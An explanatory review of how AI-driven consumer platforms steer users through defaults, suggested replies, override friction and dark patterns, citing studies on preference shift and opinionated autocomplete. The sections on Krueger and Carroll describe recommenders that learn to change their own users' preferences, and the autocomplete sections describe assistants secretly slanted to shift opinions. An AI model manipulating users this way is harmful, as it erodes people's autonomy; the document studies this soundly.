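# How AI-driven consumer platforms steer behaviour through defaults, suggestions and the cost of refusing them

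## What defaults, suggestions and override friction are

Many apps and websites offer people a ready-made next step, such as a reply to send, a product to buy, a video to watch or a question to ask a chatbot. People can accept the step or override it by doing something else. Behavioural economists, lawyers and interface designers have studied how the way these steps are presented affects what people do. Each group uses its own terms, several of which overlap, and scholars still dispute some of the definitions.

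When a friend writes to ask about dinner on Friday, a phone may suggest three replies on buttons near the keyboard: "Sure, I'll be there", "What time?" and "Sorry, I can't". Google built an early system of this kind, Smart Reply, into its email app Inbox. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues explained in *Smart Reply* (2016) that one neural network first estimated whether an incoming email was likely to get an answer from a mobile device. For the roughly 11% of messages that scored high enough, a second network ranked prepared replies by how likely each was to be the answer. The software then dropped any reply that repeated the meaning of a higher-ranked one, and displayed three. In 2016 the feature assisted with 10% of all replies people sent from Inbox on mobile devices.

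### Choice architecture and nudges

Choice architecture is the way options are arranged and presented to the person choosing. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*. *Commercial Online Choice Architecture* (Nys and Engelen, 2022) gives the example of a pub where more customers order lager if it is at eye level, whether or not the owner thought about where to put it. Every screen also has an order and layout that affect what people click. Nys and Engelen see online platforms as different because companies design the layout deliberately, with large resources and for commercial ends.

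In the reply example, the choice architecture includes the number of buttons, their order, their wording and what happens after a tap. Google's network scored positive replies much higher than refusals such as "I can't make it". Kannan and colleagues thought this reflected how people write email, since people may agree more often than they refuse and may prefer to refuse less bluntly. They added a rule "to give the user a real choice". If the top two replies included a positive one and none of the top three was negative, the software ran a second search among refusals only and put the best of them in third place. Without the rule, people could have accepted with one tap but would have had to type a refusal.

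Of the suggestions that people used, 45% came from the first position, 35% from the second and 20% from the third. These differences do not reflect position alone, because the first position also held the reply the network ranked most probable, and the third usually held a deliberately different one.

Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as any aspect of choice architecture that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge* (Mills, 2022) quotes their further condition that the intervention must be "easy and cheap to avoid". Putting fruit in front of the cake in a cafeteria is a nudge, but banning or taxing cake is not.

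In *'Hypernudge'*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) leaves out the condition that a nudge be easy to avoid. She then uses a speed hump as her example of a simple nudge, although a driver who ignores the hump risks discomfort and damage to the car. Mills doubts that a speed hump qualifies, for that reason. Scholars also disagree over whether a nudge has to be good for the person. Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to leave people better off "as judged by themselves". In *A Better Nudge Definition for Behavioral Public Policy*, Tor (2026) complains that the literature, its founders included, has mostly ignored the original definition. Tor proposes a purely descriptive one, which counts as nudges the interventions that appear to work primarily through behavioural processes, whatever their goal and whether or not anyone approves of them. A descriptive definition suits the study of commercial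 platforms because it lets a researcher establish that a layout changes behaviour before anyone settles whom the change benefits.

### Preselecting, proposing and obstructing

A platform can steer people towards the option it favours in three ways. It can preselect the option, so that it takes effect unless the person intervenes. It can suggest the option and wait for a response. Or it can make the alternatives harder to reach. One product may do all three at once, but they work differently and call for different evidence.

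A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. Autoplay on a video service is a default because the next video starts unless the viewer stops it. People tend to stay with defaults, and the effect can be large. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) cites an American study of workplace pensions in which automatic enrolment raised participation among new employees from 49% to 86%, although employees could leave the scheme in both cases.

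A suggestion takes effect only if the person accepts it. The three replies on the phone are suggestions, and so are the offers chatbots often make at the end of an answer. These offers are not defaults, because nothing happens if the user stays silent, but they still take attention. In *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'*, a TechRadar writer describes feeling uneasy and mildly guilty about leaving such an offer unanswered, as if walking away from the chatbot meant ignoring a person. The writer turned off a setting named "Show follow up suggestions in chats", but the "Want me to" offers kept coming.

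The usual measure of a suggestion's success is its acceptance rate, the share of suggestions shown that people accept. The 10% figure for Smart Reply is instead a share of all mobile replies, including replies to messages for which the system showed no suggestion.

Override friction is the time, effort, attention or discomfort involved in refusing, changing or undoing what the system proposes. According to heise online's *"Smart" replies in Apple Mail*, suggested replies on the Mac always appear when Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, is active. They may cover the text field, so that the user has to click them away before typing. Apple put the switch to remove them in the keyboard settings, behind an "Edit" button next to "Input sources", rather than with the other Apple Intelligence controls. The dating app OkCupid offers AI-written opening messages on iPhones. In *AI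 powered intro suggestions iOS only*, OkCupid tells members who do not want them to disable Apple Intelligence entirely, which also turns off every other feature in the set.

For *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) collected 90 examples of AI features that companies had added to 53 existing apps and programs. Notion, a note-taking and database program, put an AI summary field into each new database by default. Users could delete other fields with a "delete property" command, but for the AI field the menu offered only "ignore property". Snapchat kept its AI assistant at the top of the conversation list, and users could not remove it from there even if they never wrote to it. Other apps let people decline an AI feature only with phrases like "maybe later". The three researchers gathered examples that they and their contacts happened to come across, and they say the collection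 is not representative. It therefore shows that such designs exist in widely used products, but not how common they are.

Defaults and suggestions also combine. In Google Messages, tapping a suggested reply has long sent it immediately. In June 2026, as Android Authority reported in *Google Messages finally rolls out a better way to use Smart Replies*, Google introduced a "Tap to draft" setting, which puts the reply in the text box so that the user can edit or delete it before sending. Google kept instant sending as the default. The reply is a suggestion, but what happens when the user taps it is a default that most users may never have thought about. Users can change it under "Suggestions and actions" in the Messages settings, which they open from the profile menu. On the iPhone, according to Apple's user guide, a tap only drafts the reply and the user then presses send. The suggestions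 are much the same, but an accidental tap is harder to undo in Google Messages, under its default setting, than on the iPhone.

### Sludge and dark patterns

In a short editorial, *Nudge, not sludge* (2018), Thaler gave the name "sludge" to activities that amount to "nudging for evil" and make wise decisions harder. He told Quartz, for *Sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels*, that sludge combines "friction and bad intentions". Sunstein's definition in *Sludge Audits* (2022) doesn't require bad intentions. It covers "excessive or unjustified frictions", such as paperwork that takes up time or humiliates people. A subscription that customers can start online but cancel only by telephone fits both definitions.

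Definitions of sludge differ on whether it includes designs that harm people without slowing them down. Newall (2022), in *What is sludge?*, gives an example from online gambling. Gambling sites let customers limit their own monthly deposits, and some offered a menu of ready-made limits of up to £100,000. When the Behavioural Insights Team, originally a British government unit, replaced the menu with an empty box, the average limit that gamblers set fell by 40%. The menu made a bad choice easier without adding friction, so it falls outside Sunstein's definition, though Newall thinks it fits Thaler's. Newall would extend "sludge" to any technique that leaves people worse off by their own judgment. Shahab and Lades (2021), in *Sludge and transaction costs*, use "sludge" for designs that make good decisions harder and "dark nudging" for designs that make bad decisions easier. Their distinction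 is more useful for analysing digital platforms, because a company can make accepting easier without making refusing harder, or the reverse.

Interface designers have an older term, "dark pattern", which Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer with a doctorate in cognitive science, coined in 2010. These details come from Deceptive Patterns' *Dr Harry Brignull*, a page on the website he founded that year. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) quotes his original description of dark patterns as tricks that make people buy or sign up for "things that you didn't mean to". Later researchers added categories, and two of them matter for suggestions. Nagging means repeating the same request, and obstruction means blocking the way to something the user wants. By 2024 there were so many lists that Gray and colleagues merged them, reducing more than 200 named patterns to 64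 types on three levels of generality, according to *A Comparative Study of How People With and Without ADHD Recognise and Avoid Dark Patterns on Social Media* (2025).

Brignull now prefers the term "deceptive pattern". In Deceptive Patterns' *Chapter 1. A primer on design industry terminology*, he concedes that not all of the patterns deceive, and with lawyers he writes "deceptive or manipulative". The AI features in *Imposing AI* are an example. Beignon and colleagues sorted them under existing categories such as nagging and "bad defaults", but found that Brignull's first definition did not fit. The complaint is about pressure, since people who meet an AI button they cannot remove know what it is, and nobody has tricked them into a purchase.

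### What machine learning adds

A display that puts fruit in front of cake is the same for every customer and stays fixed. Software that learns from data can tailor what each person sees and keep changing it. Yeung calls this a "hypernudge", and her main example is the navigation in Google Maps. If a driver ignores an instruction to turn left, the software recalculates from the car's new position and issues another instruction, using live data on both the traffic and the driver. Yeung describes a loop in which the system adjusts a person's choices in response to their behaviour, sends data back to the company for other uses, and adjusts the choices again in response to trends across all users. She distinguishes this from automated decisions, such as those of an online lender, where the machine decides and the person has no say. She also calls hypernudges extremely powerful, but she bases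 this on legal and political argument and does not measure how much they change what people do.

Personalisation is the most familiar addition. ChatGPT now shows advertisements to some users. Switching off ad personalisation limits how much of a user's history the system draws on, but OpenAI's help page says these users will still see advertisements that match their current conversation.

Companies also test constantly. Deceptive Patterns describes how large platforms record clicks and scrolling and run A/B tests, in which they show different versions of a page to different users and compare the results. In a similar test, the Smart Reply engineers switched off the part of the system that kept the three replies different from one another, and clicks on suggestions fell by about 7.5% in relative terms. Testing for clicks favoured a wider choice in this case, but it would favour a narrower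 one if that drew more clicks.

The newest kind of suggestion is text that a model writes on the spot. In 2016, Smart Reply could only pick from a prepared set of replies that human raters had helped to check. On the current Pixel Watch, a language model writes the replies, though users can switch to "Basic" for pre-written ones such as "Yes" or "No", or to "None". No one at the company reads the model's replies before the user sees them, and an outside auditor cannot get a full list of the replies users might see.

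Stuart Mills, an economist, doubts that hypernudges are a new kind of nudge. He argues that personalisation does not need big data. In one American programme, school districts texted students about their financial aid applications, and a short script chose each message according to whether the student had not begun, had begun or had finished. Those nudges were personalised, but nobody would call them hypernudges. Being hidden does not set hypernudges apart either, because several experiments found that ordinary nudges still work after people learn about them. The remaining differences are the speed of change and the response to feedback. Mills therefore treats hypernudges as arrangements of ordinary nudges, defining them as "systems of nudges which change over time and in response to feedback".

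Refusing an AI-driven suggestion can mean refusing a whole series of them, which changes what there is to measure. A driver can ignore a speed hump once by crossing it at full speed, but a driver who ignores the navigation keeps getting new instructions until he complies or turns it off. Mills calls the accumulated effort of these refusals the burden of avoidance. He adds a burden of understanding, because users can hardly work out why they see what they see, and a burden of experimentation, because the system has to try things out on them to learn. Each refusal may be trivial while the whole series is not, and on some services the only way to end the series is to leave.

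By this test, the phone that suggests three replies may not be a hypernudge. Google says the model on the Pixel Watch does not learn from the user's responses, so declining today's suggestions does not affect tomorrow's. A chatbot that ends every answer with a new offer based on what the user has just written comes much closer to being one, even though each offer is only a line of text.

### What the evidence has to establish

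The definitions leave open three questions about any particular design that need evidence to answer. One is whether the suggestion changes the immediate choice. High use does not prove that it does, because many people who tapped "Sure, I'll be there" would have typed the same thing. A researcher has to compare them with similar people who saw other suggestions or none.

Another question is whether the change lasts. Someone who accepts cheerful ready-made replies all week may return to their usual style once the buttons disappear, or may keep writing cheerfully out of habit. A preference shift is a change in what a person wants or believes that outlasts the single choice, so researchers have to look for it after the suggestions have stopped.

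Whether a person could easily have refused depends partly on the number of taps, menus and repeated prompts involved. It also depends on whether people know that a setting exists and what else they lose by using it. OkCupid's members, for example, lose other things when they switch off Apple Intelligence. Thaler and Sunstein count a design as a nudge only if people can avoid it easily and cheaply, and most accounts of coercion also consider how much a person would lose by refusing.

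## Why suggestions are accepted, and how repeated acceptance could change preferences

Psychologists usually give three reasons why people stay with a default. Choosing something else takes effort. People may read the default as a recommendation, which researchers call implied endorsement. They may also treat it as a reference point, as if they already had it, and see any other choice as giving something up.

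All three could apply to the suggested replies on a phone. When someone is invited to dinner, tapping "Sure, I'll be there" is quicker than typing a refusal. The person might also take the suggestion as a sign of what people normally answer, or start to think of the dinner as half agreed. Making it quicker to refuse would reduce the effort of refusing, but it would do little for someone who thinks the suggestion shows the expected answer.

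### What makes people stay with a default

To separate the three causes, Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, asked people to imagine a home renovation. The contractor had fitted 18 bulbs, either cheap incandescent or efficient but expensive fluorescent, and offered to swap them without charging for labour. In the first experiment, with 190 people, 44% chose incandescent bulbs when these were already in place, compared with 20% when fluorescent bulbs were. Afterwards people rated how much they had chosen an option because it was easier, because the contractor seemed to want it, or because most people would do the same. None of these ratings predicted who kept the default.

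The thoughts people wrote down before choosing predicted their choices. People tended to list the advantages of the installed bulb first, and to list more of them. Dinner and colleagues explain this with query theory, according to which people search their memory for reasons one option at a time, and the first search makes the second less productive. They tested the idea by telling another 126 people which reasons to list first. The default shifted choices by 39 percentage points when people began with the reasons for the installed bulb, but by only 7 points, which was not statistically significant, when they began with the reasons for the other bulb.

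This is good evidence that a default can work by changing what people think about, but weaker evidence against effort as an explanation, because the choice was imaginary and the contractor would have done all the work.

The same problem affects *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 58 datasets on defaults. Two trained raters judged how strongly each default was likely to involve endorsement, a reference point and ease. Defaults had larger effects when the raters saw endorsement or a reference point. Ease made no detectable difference, but the original studies had hardly varied it. Jachimowicz and colleagues contrast them with Chile, where people could once opt out of organ donation by ticking a box and later needed a notarised statement. How easy it is to refuse also varies a great deal across consumer platforms. Pixel Watch users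 can set suggested replies to "None", while Snapchat users could not remove the AI assistant from the top of their conversation list. The finding on ease may therefore not apply to these platforms.

Implied advice is hard to isolate too. *Default as advice?* (2021) describes an online experiment in which 1,076 people in the Netherlands made hypothetical pension choices. Preselecting an option had a somewhat smaller effect when the researchers removed the hint of advice, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that people were at least partly choosing what took the least effort, but the result would have been the same if people had treated the preselected option as their reference point. *The golden halo of defaults in simple choices* reports eye-tracking experiments which suggest that people choose defaults because they value them more, rather than because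 they follow a quick rule of thumb. In choices between two products, this apparent gain in value was large enough to sway people towards treats, but it had much less effect for practical products.

The effort of making a decision matters more when the decision is complicated and involves real money. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account. They attribute the effect of automatic enrolment largely to the mental effort of thinking through savings scenarios and to present bias, the tendency to give immediate costs and benefits extra weight.

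Present bias can keep people in a default even when leaving it takes little effort. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, the economists Carroll, Choi and colleagues model leaving a default as more trouble on some days than on others, so people wait for a convenient day, and those with present bias keep putting it off. Their data come from an American company that once required new employees to say within 30 days whether they wanted to join the pension plan. Enrolment soon after hiring was 28 percentage points higher than under a later system that left people out unless they phoned to join. Many of those who stayed out under the later system had apparently not decided against saving. Someone who means to turn off suggested replies but never opens the settings may be in the same position.

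### A small model of the cost of overriding

Economists can represent these causes as a single cost, c. In *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, Goldin and Reck (2020) assume that people behave as if leaving the default had this cost, and leave it only when the alternative is better by more than c. The same rule applies to a suggestion if refusing it takes more effort than accepting it.

Suppose a shopping app proposes a product, and each user has one alternative in mind. In this invented example, the alternative is worth between 5 dollars less and 5 dollars more than the proposal, with users spread evenly across that range. If users override the proposal only when their alternative is worth over c dollars more, the share who override is (5 − c)/10.

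| Override cost c | Users who override | Users who accept but would prefer the alternative | Average loss per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | 0% | $0 |
| $1 | 40% | 10% | $0.45 |
| $3 | 20% | 30% | $1.05 |

The loss is measured against a world in which overriding is free. When overriding costs 3 dollars, 30% of users give up an alternative that was better by 1.50 dollars on average, a loss of 0.45 dollars per user when averaged over all users. Another 20% override and pay 3 dollars each, which adds 0.60 dollars per user. When overriding costs 1 dollar, the total loss is 0.45 dollars per user, and 0.40 of that comes from people who override, so a study that counted only the people who gave in would miss most of the loss.

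In this example, acceptance rises from 50% to 80% although the proposal has not improved. At a cost of 3 dollars, three in eight of those who accept would have preferred something else. If the proposal suited people better, so that the alternative ranged from 8 dollars worse to 2 dollars better, a cost of 3 dollars would stop everyone from overriding the proposal, but the average loss would be only 0.20 dollars.

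The model leaves out any effect of the proposal on how people search. Chadd, Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay (*Choosing to search*, 2025) found experimentally that a default can serve as a reference point that raises the standard people hold out for. People who rejected the default were then likely to find a better option by searching. A suggestion may therefore help some of the people who refuse it.

It is also unclear how much of c is a real loss. Someone who dislikes filling in forms is worse off for filling one in. Someone who overestimates the trouble loses less than their behaviour implies, and someone who never noticed the setting may lose almost nothing by changing it. If none of the 3 dollars is real, the average loss in the example falls from 1.05 to 0.45 dollars, because only the missed alternatives count. Goldin and Reck argue that researchers can infer people's preferences and the apparent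 size of c from records of choices, but can hardly infer what share of c is real.

That share affects whether a well-meaning designer should remove the default and make everyone choose. In the example with c at 3 dollars, doing so leaves users better off on average only if less than about 19% of the cost is real. Above that, the trouble of choosing outweighs the benefit of better choices. Goldin and Reck calculated a threshold of 8% for one company's pension plan, or about 160 dollars for the median employee, assuming that employees choose well when they do choose. Above that threshold, the best default was the contribution rate that the fewest employees would opt out of.

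### How a platform picks a suggestion

The platform decides which option gets the advantage of being the easy one. In simplified form, a system that ranks suggestions by expected revenue works like this:

1. It generates candidates, such as products similar to those the user has viewed, or follow-up questions written by a language model.
2. It predicts how likely the user is to accept each candidate.
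3. It multiplies each probability by what an acceptance is worth to the business.
4. It shows the candidate with the highest result.
5. It logs whether the user accepted, ignored or dismissed the suggestion.
6. Engineers, or an automatic process, retrain the system on the new records, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose users accept product A 30% of the time and each sale earns the platform $1. They accept product B 20% of the time, and each sale earns $2. Showing A earns $0.30 on average and showing B earns $0.40, so the platform shows B, although more people would have accepted A. The platform would switch to A only if users accepted it more than 40% of the time.

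The records can then distort the next round of training. If the platform always shows B, it gets no new information about A. It also records an acceptance the same way whether the user liked the product or found the alternative too much trouble. In the override model, raising c from 1 to 3 dollars raises acceptance from 60% to 80%, and a system trained on those records would count the increase as an improvement in the suggestions.

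At least one company trains its suggestions on more than clicks. *Quality Over Clicks* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Alibaba's international commerce group built for its AI shopping assistant, which suggests follow-up questions for customers to click. A newly launched assistant has too few clicks for reliable predictions; one earlier method needed more than 20 million interaction records. The team also objected in principle to relying on clicks, because customers may click on a question that the assistant cannot answer or that contains false information.

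The engineers first trained a small language model on conversations in which customers had clicked a suggestion. They then used reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. A larger language model scored each suggested question on three criteria:

- answerability, meaning that the question falls within what the shopping assistant can handle;
- factuality, meaning that it contains no false claims or impossible prices;
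- information gain, meaning that it adds something to the customer's request, such as a brand, a feature or a budget.

The system multiplies the three scores, so a suggestion that scores zero on one criterion scores zero overall. The team then retrained the model on conversations in which nobody had clicked, choosing those where the model's suggestions varied most in quality and assuming that these were the hard cases. Performance stopped improving after three rounds.

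Sun and colleagues report that, in a live test, their system produced 6.8% more chat activity, 8.5% more orders and 12.8% more sales by value than a simpler version trained by reinforcement learning. The reward contained no term for sales, so the extra sales were a by-product. Part of the reason may be that a customer who asks a question naming a brand and a budget is already close to buying. The three criteria keep out useless and false suggestions, but they do not measure whether the customer is better off for buying something.

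### How a system could change its own users

The ranking loop predicts people's tastes, but Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system can also become more accurate by making its users more predictable. They call any change that a system causes in its own inputs "auto-induced distributional shift". A news service might publish inflammatory articles that drive moderate readers away. Repeated exposure to a story might also make readers find it more believable and want more of the same. Both processes can make clicks easier to predict, but only the second involves a change in preferences. Such shifts are not always bad. For example, a system that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing crashes.

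Engineers might hope to avoid the problem by training a system only on its immediate results, so that it gets no later reward for changing users. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which a program chooses each round to "cooperate" or "defect". Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. A program that learns only from the current round should defect, and the basic learning programs did.

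The researchers then trained many programs and periodically replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Programs that cooperated benefited from their own cooperation in earlier rounds, so they scored well and were copied. Cooperation often spread through large groups as a result, even though no program was itself trained to improve results beyond the current round. One common learning method, Q-learning, kept cooperating in three of five runs without any copying. The copying step resembles keeping the winner of each A/B test, so a company that does this could end up with a system that changes its users without anyone intending it.

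Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which showing an article always increased the reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw came back less often. Readers' interests were therefore certain to drift, and the researchers tested whether copying the best programs would increase that drift. With copying, the programs became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. The audience usually ended up as a single type of reader. The extra drift appeared only in programs that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, which suggests that better systems may pose more of this risk.

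The team tried to fix this by repeatedly moving programs between separate copies of the environment, so that none stayed to benefit from changes it had made. This largely worked in the simple game but not in the news service.

### Estimating and penalising the shift

Before launching a recommender, a company could instead try to estimate how it will change people's preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) developed a way to do this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represent a person's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u_t, and an item of content as another list, x_t. The value the person gets from the item is the product u_t · x_t, which is high when the two lists match.

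The researchers train a model on past records to estimate which preferences would best explain each person's choices, and how those preferences tend to change after the person sees different content. They then run the new recommender on simulated people, feeding each simulated choice back in as if it were real, to forecast how preferences would develop.

To decide whether a change in preferences is worrying, the paper compares it with a "safe" path. The simplest safe path keeps the person's initial preferences. Another follows the preferences the person would have developed if the recommender had picked content at random, which the paper calls "natural" shifts. The distance from a safe path is the expected value of u_t · x_t − u_t^safe · x_t, summed over time. It measures how much more the person values the content than they would have with the safe preferences.

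They compared a myopic recommender, which maximises immediate engagement, with a long-term one, which maximises engagement over a longer period. They also trained a second long-term recommender whose score included the value of its content under both sets of safe preferences. The results are averages over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Recommender | Value under the preferences users ended up with at each step | Value under initial preferences | Value under "natural" preferences |
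|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but with content that would have been worth nothing to users with their original preferences. The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this reduction as slight, though a company that depends on advertising would probably disagree. When they replaced the simulated users' true behaviour with a model learned from records, the model overrated the unpenalised recommender but still ranked it below the penalised one.

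The researchers designed the simulation so that the service would benefit from manipulating users. Simulated users were more predictable, and so easier to keep engaged, when their preferences were near certain points. They also shifted their preferences towards what they expected the service to offer, a rule taken from an economic theory of chosen preferences. The method estimates the changes in preferences well under these conditions, but it relies on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and nobody could directly check the preferences it infers for real users.

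Deciding which path of preference change counts as safe is also a value judgment. If someone discovers jazz through good recommendations and is glad of it, the measure would flag the change as suspicious, because their preferences have moved away from both their initial and their "natural" ones. Carroll and colleagues accept such false alarms for the sake of caution, and say that a system should not actively try to keep people's preferences fixed.

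Krueger and colleagues would often rather remove a system's incentive to change people than reward it for keeping them the same, since good arguments also change people's minds. But this may not be enough, because in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues even the myopic recommender pushed users' preferences towards one spot, though less strongly than the long-term recommender did.

More recent work applies the idea to chatbots, which may cause a person's way of reasoning to drift. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* that people phrase questions according to what they already believe, and that chatbots then tailor the answers to them. Over many conversations, people might ask a narrower range of questions, check less and grow more confident without having learned anything new.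 Relatives who never use a chatbot could pick up the same lower standard of evidence. To interrupt the process, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues propose habits such as asking for the strongest counterargument, or stopping after rephrasing the same question several times. They present all this as conjecture and a plan for research. Their paper has no equations, so it does not predict how large the drift would be.

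### How small steps could add up

Accepting suggestions might gradually shift a user's preferences toward what the system suggests. Suppose each accepted suggestion closes 2% of the remaining gap between the two. If the user accepts half of the suggestions, each one shown closes 1% of the remaining gap on average. After 100 suggestions, or ten days at ten a day, about 37% of the original gap would remain (0.99^100).

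All of these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. With a pull of 0.2% per acceptance instead of 2%, about 90% of the gap would remain. If the pull stayed at 2% but suggestions influenced people just by appearing on the screen, as in the simulated news service, only 13% would remain. The calculation also assumes that nothing pulls the user back towards their old preferences, as friends and habits might. If the user recovered 1% of the distance they had moved after each suggestion, then 57% of the gap would remain after 100 suggestions, and it would never fall below half.

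The system may also move towards the user. If each closed 1% of the remaining gap with every suggestion, 13% of the original gap would remain after 100 suggestions, but the user and the system would each have closed only 43% of it. The company's records would look much the same if the user had done all the moving, since acceptance could rise in either case. Making suggestions harder to override could also raise acceptance without changing anyone's preferences.

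None of these models can show whether real preferences change this way, or how fast. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much harmful or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. There is some evidence that a default's effects can outlast it. In the Afghan experiment, automatically enrolled employees changed their attitudes to saving and were more likely to choose to save after the study had ended. But savers can see their money accumulate, which gives them a reason to change their minds, whereas a suggested video or reply may leave nothing comparable behind. To replace the 2% with a measured figure, researchers would have to randomly vary how many suggestions people see, then remove the suggestions and record what people choose over the following weeks.

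## Experiments with suggested replies and autocomplete

Researchers test suggested text by building a messaging app or text editor, turning suggestions on for some people at random, and comparing what the groups write and think. Most of these experiments last only a few minutes, so they can show that suggestions change a message or an opinion that day, but not how much of the change lasts a month later.

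### Smart replies between two people

*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of Google's reply suggestions in live conversations between 219 pairs of workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each pair had to agree on three ways the marketplace could better handle work that clients had unfairly rejected. The researchers randomly chose, separately for each person, who would see the suggestions, and neither partner knew whether the other had them. The conversations lasted just under seven minutes on average.

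People who had smart-reply buttons sent 10.2% more messages per minute. Smart replies made up 14.3% of the messages sent, and the researchers excluded six pairs who had mostly just tapped the buttons.

Hohenstein and colleagues estimated how a partner's smart replies affect a relationship by comparing people whose partners had the buttons with people whose partners did not. Comparing frequent users with occasional ones would not show this effect, because friendlier people may use smart replies more. Greater use made partners seem more cooperative and closer, but had no detectable effect on how dominant they seemed.

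Suspected use of smart replies had the opposite association. After the conversation, participants guessed how often their partner had used them, and those who suspected heavy use rated their partners as less cooperative, less close and more dominant. The guesses were only weakly correlated with actual use (0.22), so some people got worse ratings from partners who suspected them of smart replies they had never sent. But the researchers did not vary suspicion at random, so some participants may have suspected smart replies because they had found their partner cold.

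*Human 2.0?*, a review, attributes such penalties more to the belief that the sender has outsourced personal effort than to AI itself. They may not be universal, since *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) reports a null result in its title.

Having the buttons also made people's messages more positive, but only through the replies they tapped; the messages they typed themselves did not become significantly more positive. However, people whose partners used more smart replies did type more positive messages. They seem to have been answering friendly messages in kind rather than picking up the tone of the buttons on their own screens.

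In a second experiment, each of 291 new pairs saw Google's suggested replies, only positive suggestions, only negative ones such as "I don't get it", or none. Conversations with negative suggestions were about a third of a standard deviation more negative than those with positive or Google suggestions. When Hohenstein and colleagues excluded messages sent by tapping a suggestion, the differences almost disappeared. According to *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages*, Mieczkowski and colleagues similarly found that smart replies were more positive than human messages, but that people who saw them did not write more positively themselves.

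Google's suggested replies did not make conversations significantly more positive than having no suggestions. The clearest change in tone came from negative suggestions that the researchers deliberately chose.

### Autocomplete that takes a side

Smart replies are a few words long and rarely contain an argument, whereas autocomplete can supply whole sentences. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier research indicating that longer suggestions have more influence on the opinions people express. It also describes experiments by Arnold and colleagues in which people's reviews were more positive when they used a positively skewed text predictor and more negative when they used a negatively skewed one.

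In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether a writing assistant's suggestions could change people's opinions on a public issue. They showed 1,506 people in the United States a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society, and asked them to reply in at least five sentences. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. Hidden instructions slanted its suggestions in favour of social media for one group and against it for the other.

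Another 500 people then judged the posts sentence by sentence. In the unaided group, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good and 38% that it is bad. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

Participants' opinions shifted less than their writing did. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, both of which researchers usually call small effects.

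Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help from the assistant and took only 11.5% entirely from it, which suggests they weren't simply accepting whatever finished the job fastest. Still, haste explains part of the change in the writing. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), the assistant moved the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds by 0.38, and the posts of those who took four to six minutes by 0.20. But participants chose their own pace, so the quick writers may have differed in other ways, such as caring less about the topic.

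The experiment had two gaps. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for participants' opinions before the task, because stating a view might have committed people to it. They asked afterwards what participants had believed beforehand, but the assistant had apparently influenced those answers too. Also, no group read the same arguments without the autocomplete, so participants might just have learned something new from the arguments.

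In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four colleagues published two experiments on AI autocomplete in *Science Advances*, with 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided, and another saw suggestions from GPT-3.5, each about 24 words long and slanted in favour of testing, which they could accept with the tab key. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without autocomplete. The survey afterwards included questions on unrelated topics to disguise its purpose.

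The autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the unaided group on a scale from 1 to 5. That is about as much as if every second person had moved by one answer, for example from "not sure" to the next step towards "yes". The fixed list had a weaker effect, so the information in the arguments cannot explain the whole shift. Attention may explain part of the difference, because people can skim a list once, while autocomplete shows them another argument as they type.

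About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its words, but Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. With smart replies, people who saw the suggestions without using them typed much as they would have otherwise. The results may differ because a 24-word argument for testing gives a reader something to think about and "I like it" does not. They may also differ because Hohenstein and colleagues measured the tone of messages, not what people believed.

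The result for participants who accepted no suggestions is less reliable than the overall result, because the researchers assigned autocomplete at random but participants chose whether to use it. People who already supported testing may have refused the suggestions because they had their own arguments ready, which would make the suggestions look more influential than they were. If opponents of testing were the ones who refused, the suggestions would look less influential.

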